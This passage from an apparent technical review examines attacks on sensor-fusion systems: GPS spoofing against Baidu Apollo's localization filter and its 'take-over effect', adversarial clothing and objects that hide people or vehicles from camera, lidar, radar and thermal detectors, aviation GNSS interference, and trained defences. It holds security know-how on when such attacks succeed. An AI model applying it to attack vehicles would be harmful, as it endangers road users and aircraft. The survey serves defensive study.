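*MoHAVE* (2025) describes a system with separate groups of subnetworks for sound and picture, and a router that sets how much each group contributes. The router gave more weight to the picture group as noise rose. Adjusting the weights is useful because the best balance depends on the type of noise. In tests with fixed weights, the best weight for the sound group was 0.3 under babble but at least 0.5 under natural noise. Across the noisy tests, the router gave an average word error rate of 4.5 per cent, a modest improvement on the 4.8 per cent with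 equal fixed weights.

Even heavily masked sound remained useful to this system. In babble at −10 dB, its word error rate was 21.0 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent from lip movements alone. In Tian and Xu's tests, by contrast, altered sound made the combined network perform worse than the picture-only one. Training may explain part of this difference, because the speech system had learned from similar kinds of noise. In Meng and Wei's earlier test on emotion clips, where the noise was unfamiliar, noisy sound made the fused system perform worse than the picture alone.

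Many speech systems have no explicit reliability weight. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) estimated the influence of sound in six of them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They removed many combinations of sound and picture features, measured how much each feature changed the probability of the output words, and added up the changes for each channel. The next table gives sound's percentage of the total for four models on LRS2, a set of clips from BBC programmes.

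| Model | No added noise | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 42.7 |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 |

Llama-AVSR and Omni-AVSR relied more on the picture, mostly once the noise was louder than the speech. Auto-AVSR hardly changed, which fits its design of merging the channels with fixed learned weights. Whisper-Flamingo adapted much more on a second dataset, LRS3, where sound's share fell to 40 per cent at −10 dB. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that its picture network was tuned to LRS3 and worked poorly on LRS2. A model may therefore keep relying on noisy sound because its picture channel is weak.

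They regard the large remaining share of sound as a bias. The share alone cannot prove this, because it includes both helpful and harmful influence, and noisy sound can still be useful. A second result is more relevant to reliability. In the two models examined, the share of sound at a given noise level was about the same for clips that the model transcribed badly as for clips that it transcribed well. The models responded to noise but adjusted little for their own errors, so a computed change that adds no noticeable noise might not change the balance between sound and vision.

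Two studies of other tasks and languages also found that sound lost influence as noise rose. *Audio Does Matter* (2025) reports this for a system that finds the moment in a video that matches a written description. *VSRo-200* (2026), which covers Romanian speech, weights each channel by the uncertainty of its predictions, a rule that would be exposed to the attacks on confidence estimates described earlier. Lip reading alone had a constant word error rate of 47.8 per cent, and adding it to the sound helped most in heavy noise.

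### The limited evidence on deliberate masking

There is little evidence on deliberate masking of a reliability-weighted system. The studies that tracked weights used noise but had no adversary, and the studies with an adversary used computed changes or misleading speech. Most of the attacks listed in the survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) are also computed changes. The survey mentions an attack that used deliberate noise, but its target was a speech recogniser, not a system that weighs sound against vision.

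Noise tests are still relevant, because noise masks a sound in the same way whether or not it is deliberate. Judging by their results, a well-trained system would probably notice loud masking and rely more on its camera. But the tests do not measure the worst case, since an adversary could attack when the camera is of little use, such as when a building hides an ambulance. The speech tests also kept the speaker's face in view and the video clean, and they counted wrong words, which is a poor measure of how often a system would miss an event altogether.

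## Satellite positioning attacks replayed on recorded drives

Unlike the speech tests, research on vehicle positioning includes an adversary. The Kalman filters common in that field also calculate an explicit weight for every measurement. Junjie Shen and three co-authors published the central study, *Drift with Devil*, in 2020. It tested false satellite positions on the positioning software of Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu was already using in a taxi service. Other groups have since confirmed some of the study's findings and disputed others.

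In satellite spoofing, an attacker transmits fake satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a wrong position from them. Many engineers expected sensor fusion to defeat this attack in practice, because the satellite receiver was only one of several sensors.

### Three sensors, two sources of position

Apollo's filter combines three kinds of data. A satellite receiver supplies a position once a second. A laser scanner supplies positions five times a second by matching its scans to a stored map. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation 200 times a second, which lets the filter predict the car's movement between those positions. The system's reported accuracy was 5.4 centimetres.

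Only the satellite receiver and the laser scanner measure position. The theory described earlier implies that a system can detect a conflict between two sources but cannot determine which one is wrong. The inertial unit can help detect a sudden false jump in position, but its errors accumulate over time, so it is a poor check on a slow drift.

Apollo relied only on its positioning software to determine whether the car was in its lane, and its obstacle detection software did not check the position estimate. If the estimate drifted to the right, the car steered left to correct an error that did not exist. On a typical local road, a deviation of 0.895 metres would take the car off the road and one of 2.405 metres would put it fully into the neighbouring lane. On a highway, the figures were 1.945 and 2.855 metres.

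### How often fusion held

The researchers first calculated how far false satellite data could push the estimate within ten seconds. They divided a recording of about four minutes from Sunnyvale, California, into many ten-second windows. In 76 per cent of the windows, even the worst deviation they found was below 0.895 metres. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, it never exceeded 0.076 metres.

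The outlier test and the laser data explain this resistance. The outlier test kept the first false position from moving the estimate by more than about 6 centimetres. Five laser positions then arrived before the next satellite reading and pulled the estimate back. In a separate experiment, random false positions sent over two minutes pushed the estimate past the off-road threshold in 3.7 per cent of attempts and past the wrong-way threshold in 0.2 per cent.

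Real sensor noise weakened the protection considerably. In 90.3 per cent of the windows from the real drive, the worst deviation was larger than any on the noise-free drive, and in 14 per cent it exceeded 2 metres. Larger deviations may have been possible, because the calculation chose each false position separately.

### The take-over effect

In the windows with the largest deviations, the error grew faster and faster. The researchers named this the take-over effect. The false satellite data come to dominate the filter, and the outlier test then rejects the correct laser positions.

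The Kalman gain, K = P/(P + R), shows how this can start. The filter gives a satellite reading more weight when its own estimate is uncertain (large P), and laser positions correct that estimate less when they are uncertain (large R). A large P also widens the range of satellite readings that the outlier test accepts, so larger errors can pass it.

The table applies the formulas to two imaginary filters. Each receives one false satellite reading, as far from the estimate as the test allows, followed by five correct laser positions. The satellite receiver reports a variance of 0.04 square metres in both cases. For simplicity, the car stands still and no uncertainty builds up between readings.

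| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimate, P | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Variance of each laser position | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Gain of the satellite reading | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest satellite error accepted | 0.44 m | 0.88 m |
| Resulting shift of the estimate | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |
| Error left after five laser positions | 0.02 m | 0.43 m |

The confident filter has almost recovered before the next satellite reading, but the unsure one is still 43 centimetres out. The outlier test measures distance from the estimate, so a false position further from the truth can now pass. If the error keeps growing, the test eventually rejects correct laser positions. With the variances that the unsure filter has just after the satellite reading, this happens once the estimate is about 1.04 metres wrong.

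From then on, the filter has no correct position with which to reduce its error. In *Drift with Devil*, the error grew much as it did when the researchers removed the laser positions. The logs also showed laser positions failing the outlier test in the later part of these windows.

In a take-over, the system detects that the laser positions have degraded but wrongly treats the satellite data as reliable. Because the system has only two sources of position, giving one less weight gives the other more, so an appropriate response to a bad laser match also helps the attack.

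### What made take-over likely

The researchers used the filter's equations to derive four conditions that could affect the size of the deviation, then varied each one on the noise-free drive. Greater uncertainty in the filter's initial state increased the deviation, as did greater laser uncertainty, up to a plateau. Stronger acceleration in the inertial data also increased it overall. Moving the laser positions away from the filter's normal estimate had a less regular effect. Small gaps helped correct the false data and larger ones overcorrected it, but the deviation grew again once the gap was large enough for the outlier test to reject the laser positions.

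The researchers next checked which conditions accompanied take-over in the real recording.

| Condition | Odds ratio | Correlation with take-over |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's initial uncertainty | 21.09 | 0.42 |
| Laser uncertainty | 11.78 | 0.44 |
| Gap between laser position and normal estimate | 5.91 | 0.12 |
| Inertial measurement | 1.95 | 0.01 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, here windows where a condition was high and windows where it was low. Suppose take-over occurred in 5 per cent of windows with low initial uncertainty, which is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. With an odds ratio of 21.09, the odds in windows with high initial uncertainty would be 1.11, so take-over would occur in about 53 per cent of them. Take-over would then be about ten times as common,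 although its odds would be about 21 times as high.

Only the two kinds of uncertainty had odds ratios above 9, which the researchers counted as strong. The correlations for these two were slightly below 0.5, the threshold for a strong correlation. The result for the inertial measurement was not statistically significant.

These statistics are weaker evidence than they appear. A 257-second recording fits only 25 separate ten-second windows, and the reported figures imply many more, so the windows must overlap. Neighbouring windows share most of their data and are not independent cases. The controlled changes on the noise-free drive are therefore better evidence of cause, while the odds ratios indicate which causes mattered most on one drive.

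### Success rates on six recordings

For the main test, the researchers added five recordings from a South Korean dataset, three from local roads and two from highways. They started attacks at many moments in each recording and allowed each attack two minutes. In every recording, attacks with the best settings reached the off-road threshold from at least 97 per cent of the starting moments. For the wrong-way threshold, the lowest rate was 91.3 per cent in the paper's summary and 91.1 per cent in its detailed results.

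These rates are consistent with fusion withstanding the attack in 76 per cent of windows, because a two-minute attack has many more chances to coincide with a period when the filter's estimate is uncertain. Even when attacks could last only 30 seconds, the average success rate was above 75 per cent.

The headline rates depend on hindsight, because the researchers tried many settings on each recording and then selected the most successful. The best settings differed across all six recordings. With settings chosen beforehand from other recordings, the average rates were 84.2 per cent for leaving the road and 80.7 per cent for entering the wrong lane. These lower rates are a better guide to what an attacker could expect, while the headline rates show that a successful attack existed for nearly every starting moment.

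Other choices made the test harder for the attacker. The South Korean data lacked the map that Apollo's laser software needs, so the researchers supplied the true position in place of each laser position, with a typical stated uncertainty. They also picked the local drives on which the filter's uncertainty was lowest. The high success rates on these drives suggest that accurate laser positions can prevent take-over only if the filter gives them enough weight and keeps accepting them.

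Apollo's was the only production-grade software in the study. The attack also succeeded every time against two filters designed for general robotics, but those filters had errors of more than a metre without any attack. Random false positions defeated them in 72.5 to 97.4 per cent of attempts, depending on the filter and the threshold. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about well-tuned vehicle systems. The basic design, a Kalman filter, was common at the time and appeared in 14 of 18 recent papers on fused positioning at leading robotics conferences. The study did not test other designs or other companies' private systems.

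### What has changed since 2020

The researchers told 29 companies about the weakness before publishing. According to their account in the technology outlet Synced (2021), 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apollo continued to use the same fusion component up to version 10.0. The component is closed-source, so outsiders cannot easily see whether Baidu has changed the checks inside it.

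In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on 562 segments of four recorded drives, and between 98.3 and 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded. This larger test covered more roads and speeds, but the team overlapped with the original one and again used the most effective settings for each drive.

The researchers also tested a check that does not depend on the filter. A camera measures the car's distance from the lane lines, and the system raises an alarm if that distance persistently disagrees with the estimated position. The check detected all the attacks without a false alarm, on average before the deviation reached half a metre. These results are partly calculated, because the researchers took lane measurements from normal drives and added the deviation that the attack should have caused. The check remains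 vulnerable to an adversary who deceives the camera and the filter together. A second method, which compared the car's movement with a physical model, did little better than chance.

Chang (2025), in *Spoofing Attack Technology of Autonomous Vehicle Multi-Sensor Navigation System*, supports and extends the earlier account of the causes. The analysis found that the filter's initial uncertainty, the laser uncertainty, the satellite receiver's stated uncertainty and how often each sensor reports all mattered. Frequent laser readings give the filter more chances to correct itself between satellite readings. In tests on real driving data, the success rate exceeded 70 per cent in surroundings that Chang's method had classed as easy for an attacker, and 57 per cent in weather classed the same way. Rain, fog and snow can make laser positions less certain, so an accidental fault in one sensor can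 make an attack on another easier.

Zhang and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the car's motion hardly matters. In simulations without sensor noise, the gain of the satellite position rose as the car accelerated. The same false data moved the estimate up to 31 per cent further than expected when the car drove faster and turned more sharply. At a steady speed, how quickly the car turned made little difference. In real data from slow trips, Apollo's software also deviated more at higher speeds.

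The two findings can be reconciled. The earlier researchers also saw acceleration increase the deviation on their noise-free drive, but they found no significant link in the four-minute recording, perhaps because one short drive contains too little variety of motion to reveal the effect. A designer who tests a filter only at steady speeds could therefore overestimate its resistance to attack.

The newer study also reports lower success rates for the 2020 attack. With errors added to the false signals, the attack succeeded in 59.5 per cent of off-road attempts and 45.5 per cent of wrong-way attempts. Shen and his co-authors obtained 84.3 and 74.2 per cent after tripling their error estimates. The tests differ because the later error model also included an attacker's slow reactions. The lower rates suggest that success depends heavily on timing, but they do not show that Apollo had become safer.

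Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, argues that combining satellite data with inertial, laser and camera data reduces the effect of spoofing. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites the 2020 and 2025 attacks as evidence that numerical agreement between sensors may not be enough. The results are consistent with both claims, since fusion stopped most ten-second attacks and nearly all random ones but often failed against longer attacks that exploited periods when its position estimate was uncertain.

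### What the replays assume

All the success rates above assume the attacker already controls the satellite receiver's output. In the 2020 tests, the researchers replaced the recorded satellite positions with false ones and gave them the uncertainty of a normal signal. If a real attack made the receiver report higher uncertainty, the gain would fall and the laser positions would have more influence.

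The 2020 tests also assumed very precise spoofing. Their normal error model had a standard deviation of 5.8 centimetres and barely affected the results. The tripled version had a standard deviation of 17.4 centimetres. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, real spoofing is often accurate only to within metres. The tests did not cover errors that large, so they may overstate how often attacks by radio would succeed.

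Replacing only the satellite data can also understate an attack's effect on other sensors. According to the same review, some vehicles use satellite positioning to correct laser scans for the car's own movement. In those vehicles, false satellite data could distort the laser data too, so the two sources would no longer be independent.

Recorded sensor data does not change when the car steers in response to a false position. To allow for this, Shen and his co-authors calculated how Apollo's steering would have changed the recorded laser and inertial data. The attack's success rates on the Sunnyvale drive fell only slightly, from 98.0 to 97.0 per cent for leaving the road and from 97.0 to 93.9 per cent for entering the wrong lane. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other.

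They did not test a real car, citing the cost and the legal limits on spoofing. Zhang and colleagues later drove a vehicle running Apollo at 1 to 4 metres per second, and it struck the kerb. They also inserted the false positions in software instead of transmitting signals. The trial therefore showed how a moving vehicle responds to false positions, but not whether an attacker could make its receiver produce them.

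## Physical trials and records from systems in service

In a physical trial, researchers change something in the world and let the sensor turn it into data, a step they skip when they alter recordings instead. Few physical trials test systems that fuse sensor data, and most of those that do alter several sensors at once. Such trials can show that a fused system fails, but only a trial that alters one sensor and leaves the others untouched can show whether the others make up for it.

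### One camera altered, with recorded laser data

In their physical trial, Cheng and colleagues altered only the front camera's images. Three volunteers stood on a closed road, roughly where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes recording, and a camera on a tripod took the place of the car's front camera. The researchers inserted the new photographs into 30 frames of the recording and kept the original laser data and the views from the other five cameras.

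The fusion model, BEVFusion-PKU, gave the pedestrians an average detection score of 0.673 in the original recording and 0.672 in new photographs of the unaltered scene. The new photographs and the laser data showed different people in different places, but this mismatch evidently did not lower the scores by itself, since the two averages were almost equal. In photographs of the altered scene, the average fell to 0.217, and all three people scored below the study's detection threshold of 0.3. A repeat at another time of day gave a similar drop, from 0.663 to 0.253.

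This trial is directly relevant to single-modality attacks, but it used only one scene and one model. The model was one of the two that had performed worse with altered backgrounds in the dataset tests. The laser scanner never recorded the altered scene, so the trial relies on the assumption that the change would not have affected the laser data.

A simulator test partly fills that gap, because it generated both the camera and the laser data as a car approached a junction. The attack reduced the model's average precision for pedestrians from 0.457 to 0.184. Across four simulated times of day, the reduction ranged from 53 to 66 per cent. In a separate test on recorded data, the attack weakened sharply with distance, so a moving car might be affected only briefly.

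### A road trial that altered three sensors

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) drove a real car with a laser scanner, a camera and a radar towards another vehicle, closing the distance from 30 metres to 5, several times in each of two scenes. Their alteration affected all three sensors at once, and they designed it with full knowledge of the detection software. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each sensor's software detected the vehicle.

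| | Frames | Laser scanner | Camera | Radar | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 343 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| During the attack | 351 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

The fusion rule used no reliability weights. It reported the vehicle if any sensor detected it, so the fused detection rate before the attack must be at least as high as the radar's. Fusion still failed because all three sensors failed at the same time. The result changed little when the test car drove at different speeds between 5 and 20 miles per hour, or when another vehicle passed. In a second version of the trial, with 138 frames under attack, the laser scanner detected the vehicle in 6 per cent of frames, the camera in 1 per cent and the radar in none.

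The few detections also came late. The system never detected the vehicle beyond 15 metres, and detected it in only 24 per cent of frames between 10 and 5 metres. Zhu and colleagues fed the results into Apollo's planning software. The simulated car stopped 8 metres short of the vehicle without the attack, but collided in both scenes with it. They explain that tracking software usually ignores an object that appears in only a few scattered frames, so that the car does not brake for false alarms. The same filter would discard the few correct detections here.

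The detection rates before the attack allow an estimate of what would have happened if the attack had reached only one sensor, which the trial does not show. If the camera had detected nothing while the other two sensors worked normally, the any-sensor rule would still have found the vehicle in every frame, and a stricter rule that requires two of the three sensors to agree would have found it in 97 per cent. If the radar had been lost instead, the stricter rule would have found the vehicle in at least 96 per cent. An attack on one sensor should therefore cause few misdetections when a system has three sensors that each detect a nearby car well and makes a separate decision from each.

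A test on 100 scenes from the KITTI recordings, with simulated radar signals, supports this estimate. The researchers tried an earlier attack that affected the laser scanner and the camera but not the radar. The laser scanner's detection rate fell to 51 per cent and the camera's to 1 per cent, while the radar and the fused system both stayed at 100 per cent. Under the two-of-three rule, the fused system's detection rate would have been only 51 or 52 per cent.

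The any-sensor rule passes on every sensor's false alarms, a drawback that these tests did not measure. If each of three sensors raised an independent false alarm in 2 per cent of frames, the any-sensor rule would raise one in 5.9 per cent and the two-of-three rule in 0.12 per cent. The any-sensor rule protects best against attacks that hide objects, but it is the most vulnerable to attacks that invent them, because an adversary would need to deceive only one sensor to cause a false alarm.

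### Which sensor the fused result follows

The same study includes a software analysis that comes closer to altering one sensor at a time. For seven fusion systems, the researchers varied individual properties of the alteration, one at a time, that each affected mainly one sensor. They recorded the largest change in the fused confidence and scaled the results to add up to 1 for each system.

| System | Type of fusion | Laser scanner | Camera | Radar |
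|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Box Fusion | Decision | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature | 0.81 | 0.19 | not used |
| CRFNet | Feature | not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Radarnet | Feature | 0.90 | not used | 0.10 |
| LFusion | Feature | not used | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Cascaded fusion uses one sensor to propose where objects might be, as the camera did in many of the camera-radar models described earlier. In RRPN the radar makes the proposals, so the software doesn't search the image for a vehicle the radar has missed. The order in which a system uses its sensors can therefore matter more than how much information each one supplies.

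Weighted Box Fusion merges the boxes that separate detectors draw around an object and weights them by the detectors' confidence. Its three sensors had similar influence, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than the other systems. The influence figures only partly support that conclusion, because a system with evenly divided influence could still lose much of its confidence when one sensor fails.

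### Visible and thermal cameras

Some systems pair an ordinary camera with a thermal camera, which can detect a warm body in the dark. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether altered clothing could hide people from such systems. The alteration affected both cameras, so this trial too is only indirect evidence about attacks on one sensor.

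The researchers filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors between morning and nightfall, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. They took 5,220 pairs of images from the 116 videos. The next table gives the percentage of people that each detector missed. The last column comes from a computer simulation of the same kind of attack.

| Detector | Ordinary clothing | Altered clothing | Altered clothing, simulated |
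|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2 | 73.5 | 100.0 |
| Feature fusion | 19.6 | 76.5 | 100.0 |
| Late fusion | 15.3 | 79.2 | 99.8 |
| Visible camera only | 9.4 | 61.2 | 98.8 |
| Thermal camera only | 11.6 | 64.4 | 99.4 |

On average, the detectors missed 71 per cent of people in altered clothing and 14 per cent of people in ordinary clothing. They missed people in clothing with a random design no more often than people in ordinary clothing, so unusual appearance alone does not explain the effect. The alteration raised the average miss rate by 57 percentage points in the physical trial, compared with 99 in the simulation.

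All three fused detectors missed more people in altered clothing than either single-camera detector did. Fusion may not be the cause, because the fused detectors used different networks and also did worse with ordinary clothing. A system that accepted a detection from either single-camera detector would have missed between 26 and 61 per cent of people in altered clothing, depending on how often both detectors failed on the same pair of images. The best fused detector missed 73.5 per cent.

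The trial was also smaller than the number of image pairs suggests. The pairs show only five people, and images taken one second apart in the same video are very similar. The researchers had full knowledge of the detectors when they designed the alterations.

Trials with an ordinary camera alone cannot replace tests of an ordinary and a thermal camera together. In their review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) warn that such trials may overstate or understate the risk to visible-thermal systems. An intact thermal camera might still find a person whom the ordinary camera misses, or the altered image might spoil the thermal evidence when the network fuses them, as happened with laser data in the driving experiments. Miss rates for single images also cannot show whether a system recovers a person's identity over time, and they note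 that a missed detection in one frame may matter little if it does.

### How little of the literature tests fusion

Direct evidence is also scarce outside these trials. Khan and colleagues chose 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, from 124 candidates. Only seven investigated attacks on fusion systems. Three of those altered a single sensor, and four altered several.

The three single-sensor studies covered a camera, a laser scanner and a satellite receiver, and their main results come from recorded data. Of all 48 studies, 15 included real-world tests, and fewer covered varied weather and lighting. Most of the physical evidence therefore concerns a sensor working alone, so it cannot show how a fusion rule would respond.

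Sixteen of the studies proposed fusion-based defences, often without testing whether the fusion could withstand the attack. The review attributes this partly to a common assumption that redundancy alone provides security. It also cites practical obstacles. Road tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and costly vehicles, and academic researchers seldom have access to the fusion software of commercial cars. Simulators are cheaper, but they were built mainly for developing driving functions and lack realistic models of how sensors respond to interference.

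The counts cover only the papers that met the review's criteria, so they leave out other research, such as the 2026 visible-thermal trial. They also do not measure how often attacks occur outside the laboratory. Aviation has better records of that.

### Jamming and spoofing in aviation

Aircraft routinely fly through areas where someone is interfering with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out satellite signals so that a receiver cannot calculate its position, while spoofing makes it calculate a wrong one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued bulletins on both since 2022. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports that the interference has grown in intensity and sophistication, particularly around conflict zones.

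Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop receiving signals, and the navigation system can switch to other sources. During spoofing, the receiver still supplies a position, which can give the crew false confidence. EASA considers spoofing the greater safety risk because crews may take longer to detect it. Crews can also have trouble telling the two apart, because they have no specific alert to distinguish them and some of the symptoms are similar.

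Many aircraft combine satellite positions with inertial measurements, as Apollo's filter does. The manufacturer Honeywell Aerospace explains that its hybrid systems can continue on inertial data when the satellite signal disappears. These systems also use satellite data to update their position, which normally improves accuracy but can also let in a plausible false signal. How they respond to a false position varies by system.

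Official accounts indicate that some systems accept false data. EASA (2026) lists possible deviations in the hybrid position among the symptoms of spoofing and warns that inconsistent flight guidance could cause turns the crew did not command. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an aircraft may be unable to identify a false satellite signal, and its crew may be unable to deselect it.

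The effects may continue after the interference ends. EASA warns that an aircraft may show a misleading position later in the flight, for example during its approach to land, or may be unable to use satellite navigation for the rest of it. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA gives a similar warning. A system that rates a signal only by its current quality could fail to detect the error, because the signal may be genuine again while the stored position is still wrong.

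The US Department of the Interior (2026) warns that interference can degrade the combined satellite and inertial navigation of small unmanned aircraft. The aircraft may then lose functions such as obstacle avoidance or the automatic return home after losing contact with the operator.

### False terrain warnings

The clearest recorded consequence of false satellite data is a false terrain warning. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the land. If an aircraft is flying at 1,000 metres over a plain and a false signal places it beside a ridge that rises to 1,500 metres, the system would issue a pull-up warning even though its map is correct.

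In July 2024 EASA described cases in which pilots responded to false pull-up warnings by climbing rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. The 2026 bulletin reports false warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing, and notes that pull-up warnings take priority over alerts about nearby aircraft. A false pull-up warning could therefore send an aircraft into another's path while the alert about that other aircraft has lower priority.

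The FAA says that spoofing can cause repeated warnings that pilots cannot mute, and that pilots must either ignore them or carry out the required escape manoeuvre. Ignoring a warning is dangerous if it is real, and carrying out the manoeuvre is dangerous if the warning is false.

Repeated false alarms may also reduce the crew's trust in good instruments. The *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* from the RNT Foundation, a US organisation concerned with reliable navigation and timing, quotes FAA guidance that lists mistrust of flight-deck systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots. A crew that has learned to discount terrain warnings might respond too slowly to a genuine one. The crew would then have lowered the weight of a reliable source, much as the filter did in the take-over effect.

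False satellite data can affect many instruments at once. Boeing (2026) lists effects observed in aircraft, including wrong positions, shifts in time and date, false terrain warnings and errors on the weather display. The International Air Transport Association explains that flight management, terrain warning and position reporting all depend on satellite data. If several displays use the same false position, their agreement is not additional evidence that the position is right.

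A comparison with a sensor that does not use satellites is more informative. Boeing's list includes abnormal differences between ground speed and true airspeed. Wind normally accounts for the difference, so a difference that implies an impossible wind suggests that one of the sources is wrong, though the comparison alone does not show which.

In July 2026, EASA revised the bulletin but, despite these incidents, did not consider the problem an unsafe condition that required mandatory action. It kept its recommendations voluntary and said that mandatory measures might follow. Aircraft have crews, air traffic controllers and ground-based navigation aids that can catch an error, so their safety record cannot show how a vehicle without those safeguards would cope. The aviation figures also do not measure the risk to ships, which have different equipment and procedures.

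### What the counts measure

EASA publishes a regularly updated list of the most affected flight information regions, the large areas into which authorities divide airspace. In the 30 days to 25 November 2026, EASA listed 49 regions and marked 10 of them for spoofing. For the last seven days of that period, it listed 43 and marked 6. Each region counts once, whether it had a few affected aircraft or hundreds.

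The list comes mainly from data that aircraft broadcast. Each aircraft sends its position with a quality rating from 0 to 11, where 11 means the position is accurate to within 7.5 metres and 0 means the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles. EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad. It looks for regions with enough traffic where several aircraft report poor quality after a long enough period of good signals.

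This rating is itself a reliability estimate, so the method works best when the aircraft detects that its position has become poor. The method would not count a false position with a good rating as poor quality. EASA can detect some of these cases by looking for two successive positions that imply a physically impossible speed. This check can find a sudden jump but could miss a slow drift like the one in the Apollo experiments, because the implied speed would be believable.

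The figures also depend on how EASA averages the data. The Emirates region ranked second on the seven-day list but was missing from the 30-day list, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. Small changes in the number of regions are therefore weak evidence that interference has increased or decreased.

Neither the list nor an individual report establishes intent. According to the Department of the Interior, some interference in the United States is unintentional, and official testing also causes disruption. EASA's bulletin treats jamming and spoofing as suspected causes, whatever the actual cause. Even deliberate interference near a conflict may be aimed at something other than the aircraft that reports it. These records show how navigation systems respond to bad signals, but they rarely show an adversary adapting an attack to a particular fusion system.

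The published accounts also describe symptoms without giving the weights inside the navigation filter. If a position that combines satellite and inertial data drifts, the filter may have given the satellite data too much weight, or it may have rejected that data and drifted on inertial measurements alone. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the uncertainties the filter computed and a record of which measurements it accepted.

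Reporting rules make it even harder to calculate a failure rate. In its guidance, EASA lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on flight safety, because such reports had become a burden and added little information. EASA asks airlines to report all spoofing, but crews can report only what they notice. If a navigation system rejects a false signal and the flight continues normally, there may be no report, so most of the successes needed for the calculation are missing from the records.

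## Defences that train the fusion to discount an inconsistent sensor

To reject a false signal, a fusion system must determine which sensor is wrong. A sensor's own confidence is a poor guide because an attack can raise it. Several research groups have therefore trained the fusion step to compare the sensors and rely less on one whose readings are inconsistent with the others.

### The odd-one-out defence

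Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, designed a defence and tested it on models with three modalities. For a model with k modalities, it works in four steps:

1. A separate network extracts features from each modality.
2. An odd-one-out network compares all the features and outputs k + 1 probabilities. The first k give the chance that each modality is the altered one, and the last gives the chance that all of them are clean.
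3. The system merges the features in k + 1 branches. Each of the first k branches omits one modality, and the last uses them all.
4. The system adds up the branches, weighted by the probabilities.

If eᵢ is the output of branch i and oᵢ is the matching probability, the fused result is

z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + … + oₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁.

Suppose a car combines a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and an attack on the camera hides a vehicle ahead. For simplicity, assume each branch outputs a detection score. The branch without the camera gives 0.9, and the other three branches, which all use the altered image, give 0.2. If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 0.9 to an altered camera and a total of 0.1 to the other possibilities, the fused score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If the network cannot identify the altered sensor and assigns 0.25 to each of the four possibilities, the fused score is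 0.375, and a system with a detection threshold of 0.5 misses the vehicle.

Even with a probability of 0.9, the camera affects the result through branches that hold a tenth of the weight. Real branches output features instead of scores, so a large enough change could still harm the result, as in the earlier feature-fusion example.

In training, the researchers altered one modality at a time, choosing the change that caused the largest error in the current version of the whole model. They knew which modality they had altered, so they had the correct answer for the odd-one-out network in each example. They trained that network and the fusion branches together and left the feature extractors unchanged. On the KITTI driving recordings, they trained only about 3.3 per cent of the model's parameters.

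### Tests with one of three modalities altered

The researchers used three tasks:

- EPIC-Kitchens has 39,596 clips filmed from the point of view of a person doing something in a kitchen. The model names the action from the picture, the movement between frames and the sound.
- KITTI requires the model to detect road users from a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a depth map computed from a stereo pair of images.
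- CMU-MOSI has 93 videos of film reviews. The model judges whether a speaker's opinion is positive or negative from the words, the video and the sound.

The table gives the percentage of correct verbs for EPIC-Kitchens, the average precision for cars (out of 100) for KITTI and the percentage of correct judgements for CMU-MOSI. Ordinary fusion places the features side by side. The learned gate is an earlier defence that multiplies each modality's features by a weight. The researchers retrained it on altered data for this comparison. The last column gives the score of a model built without the altered modality, which is roughly the score a perfect odd-one-out network would achieve.

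| Task and altered modality | Ordinary fusion | Learned gate | Odd-one-out | Altered modality left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen verbs, none | 59.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 | – |
| Picture | 0.1 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| Movement | 0.2 | 35.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 21.3 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| Cars, none | 93.5 | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
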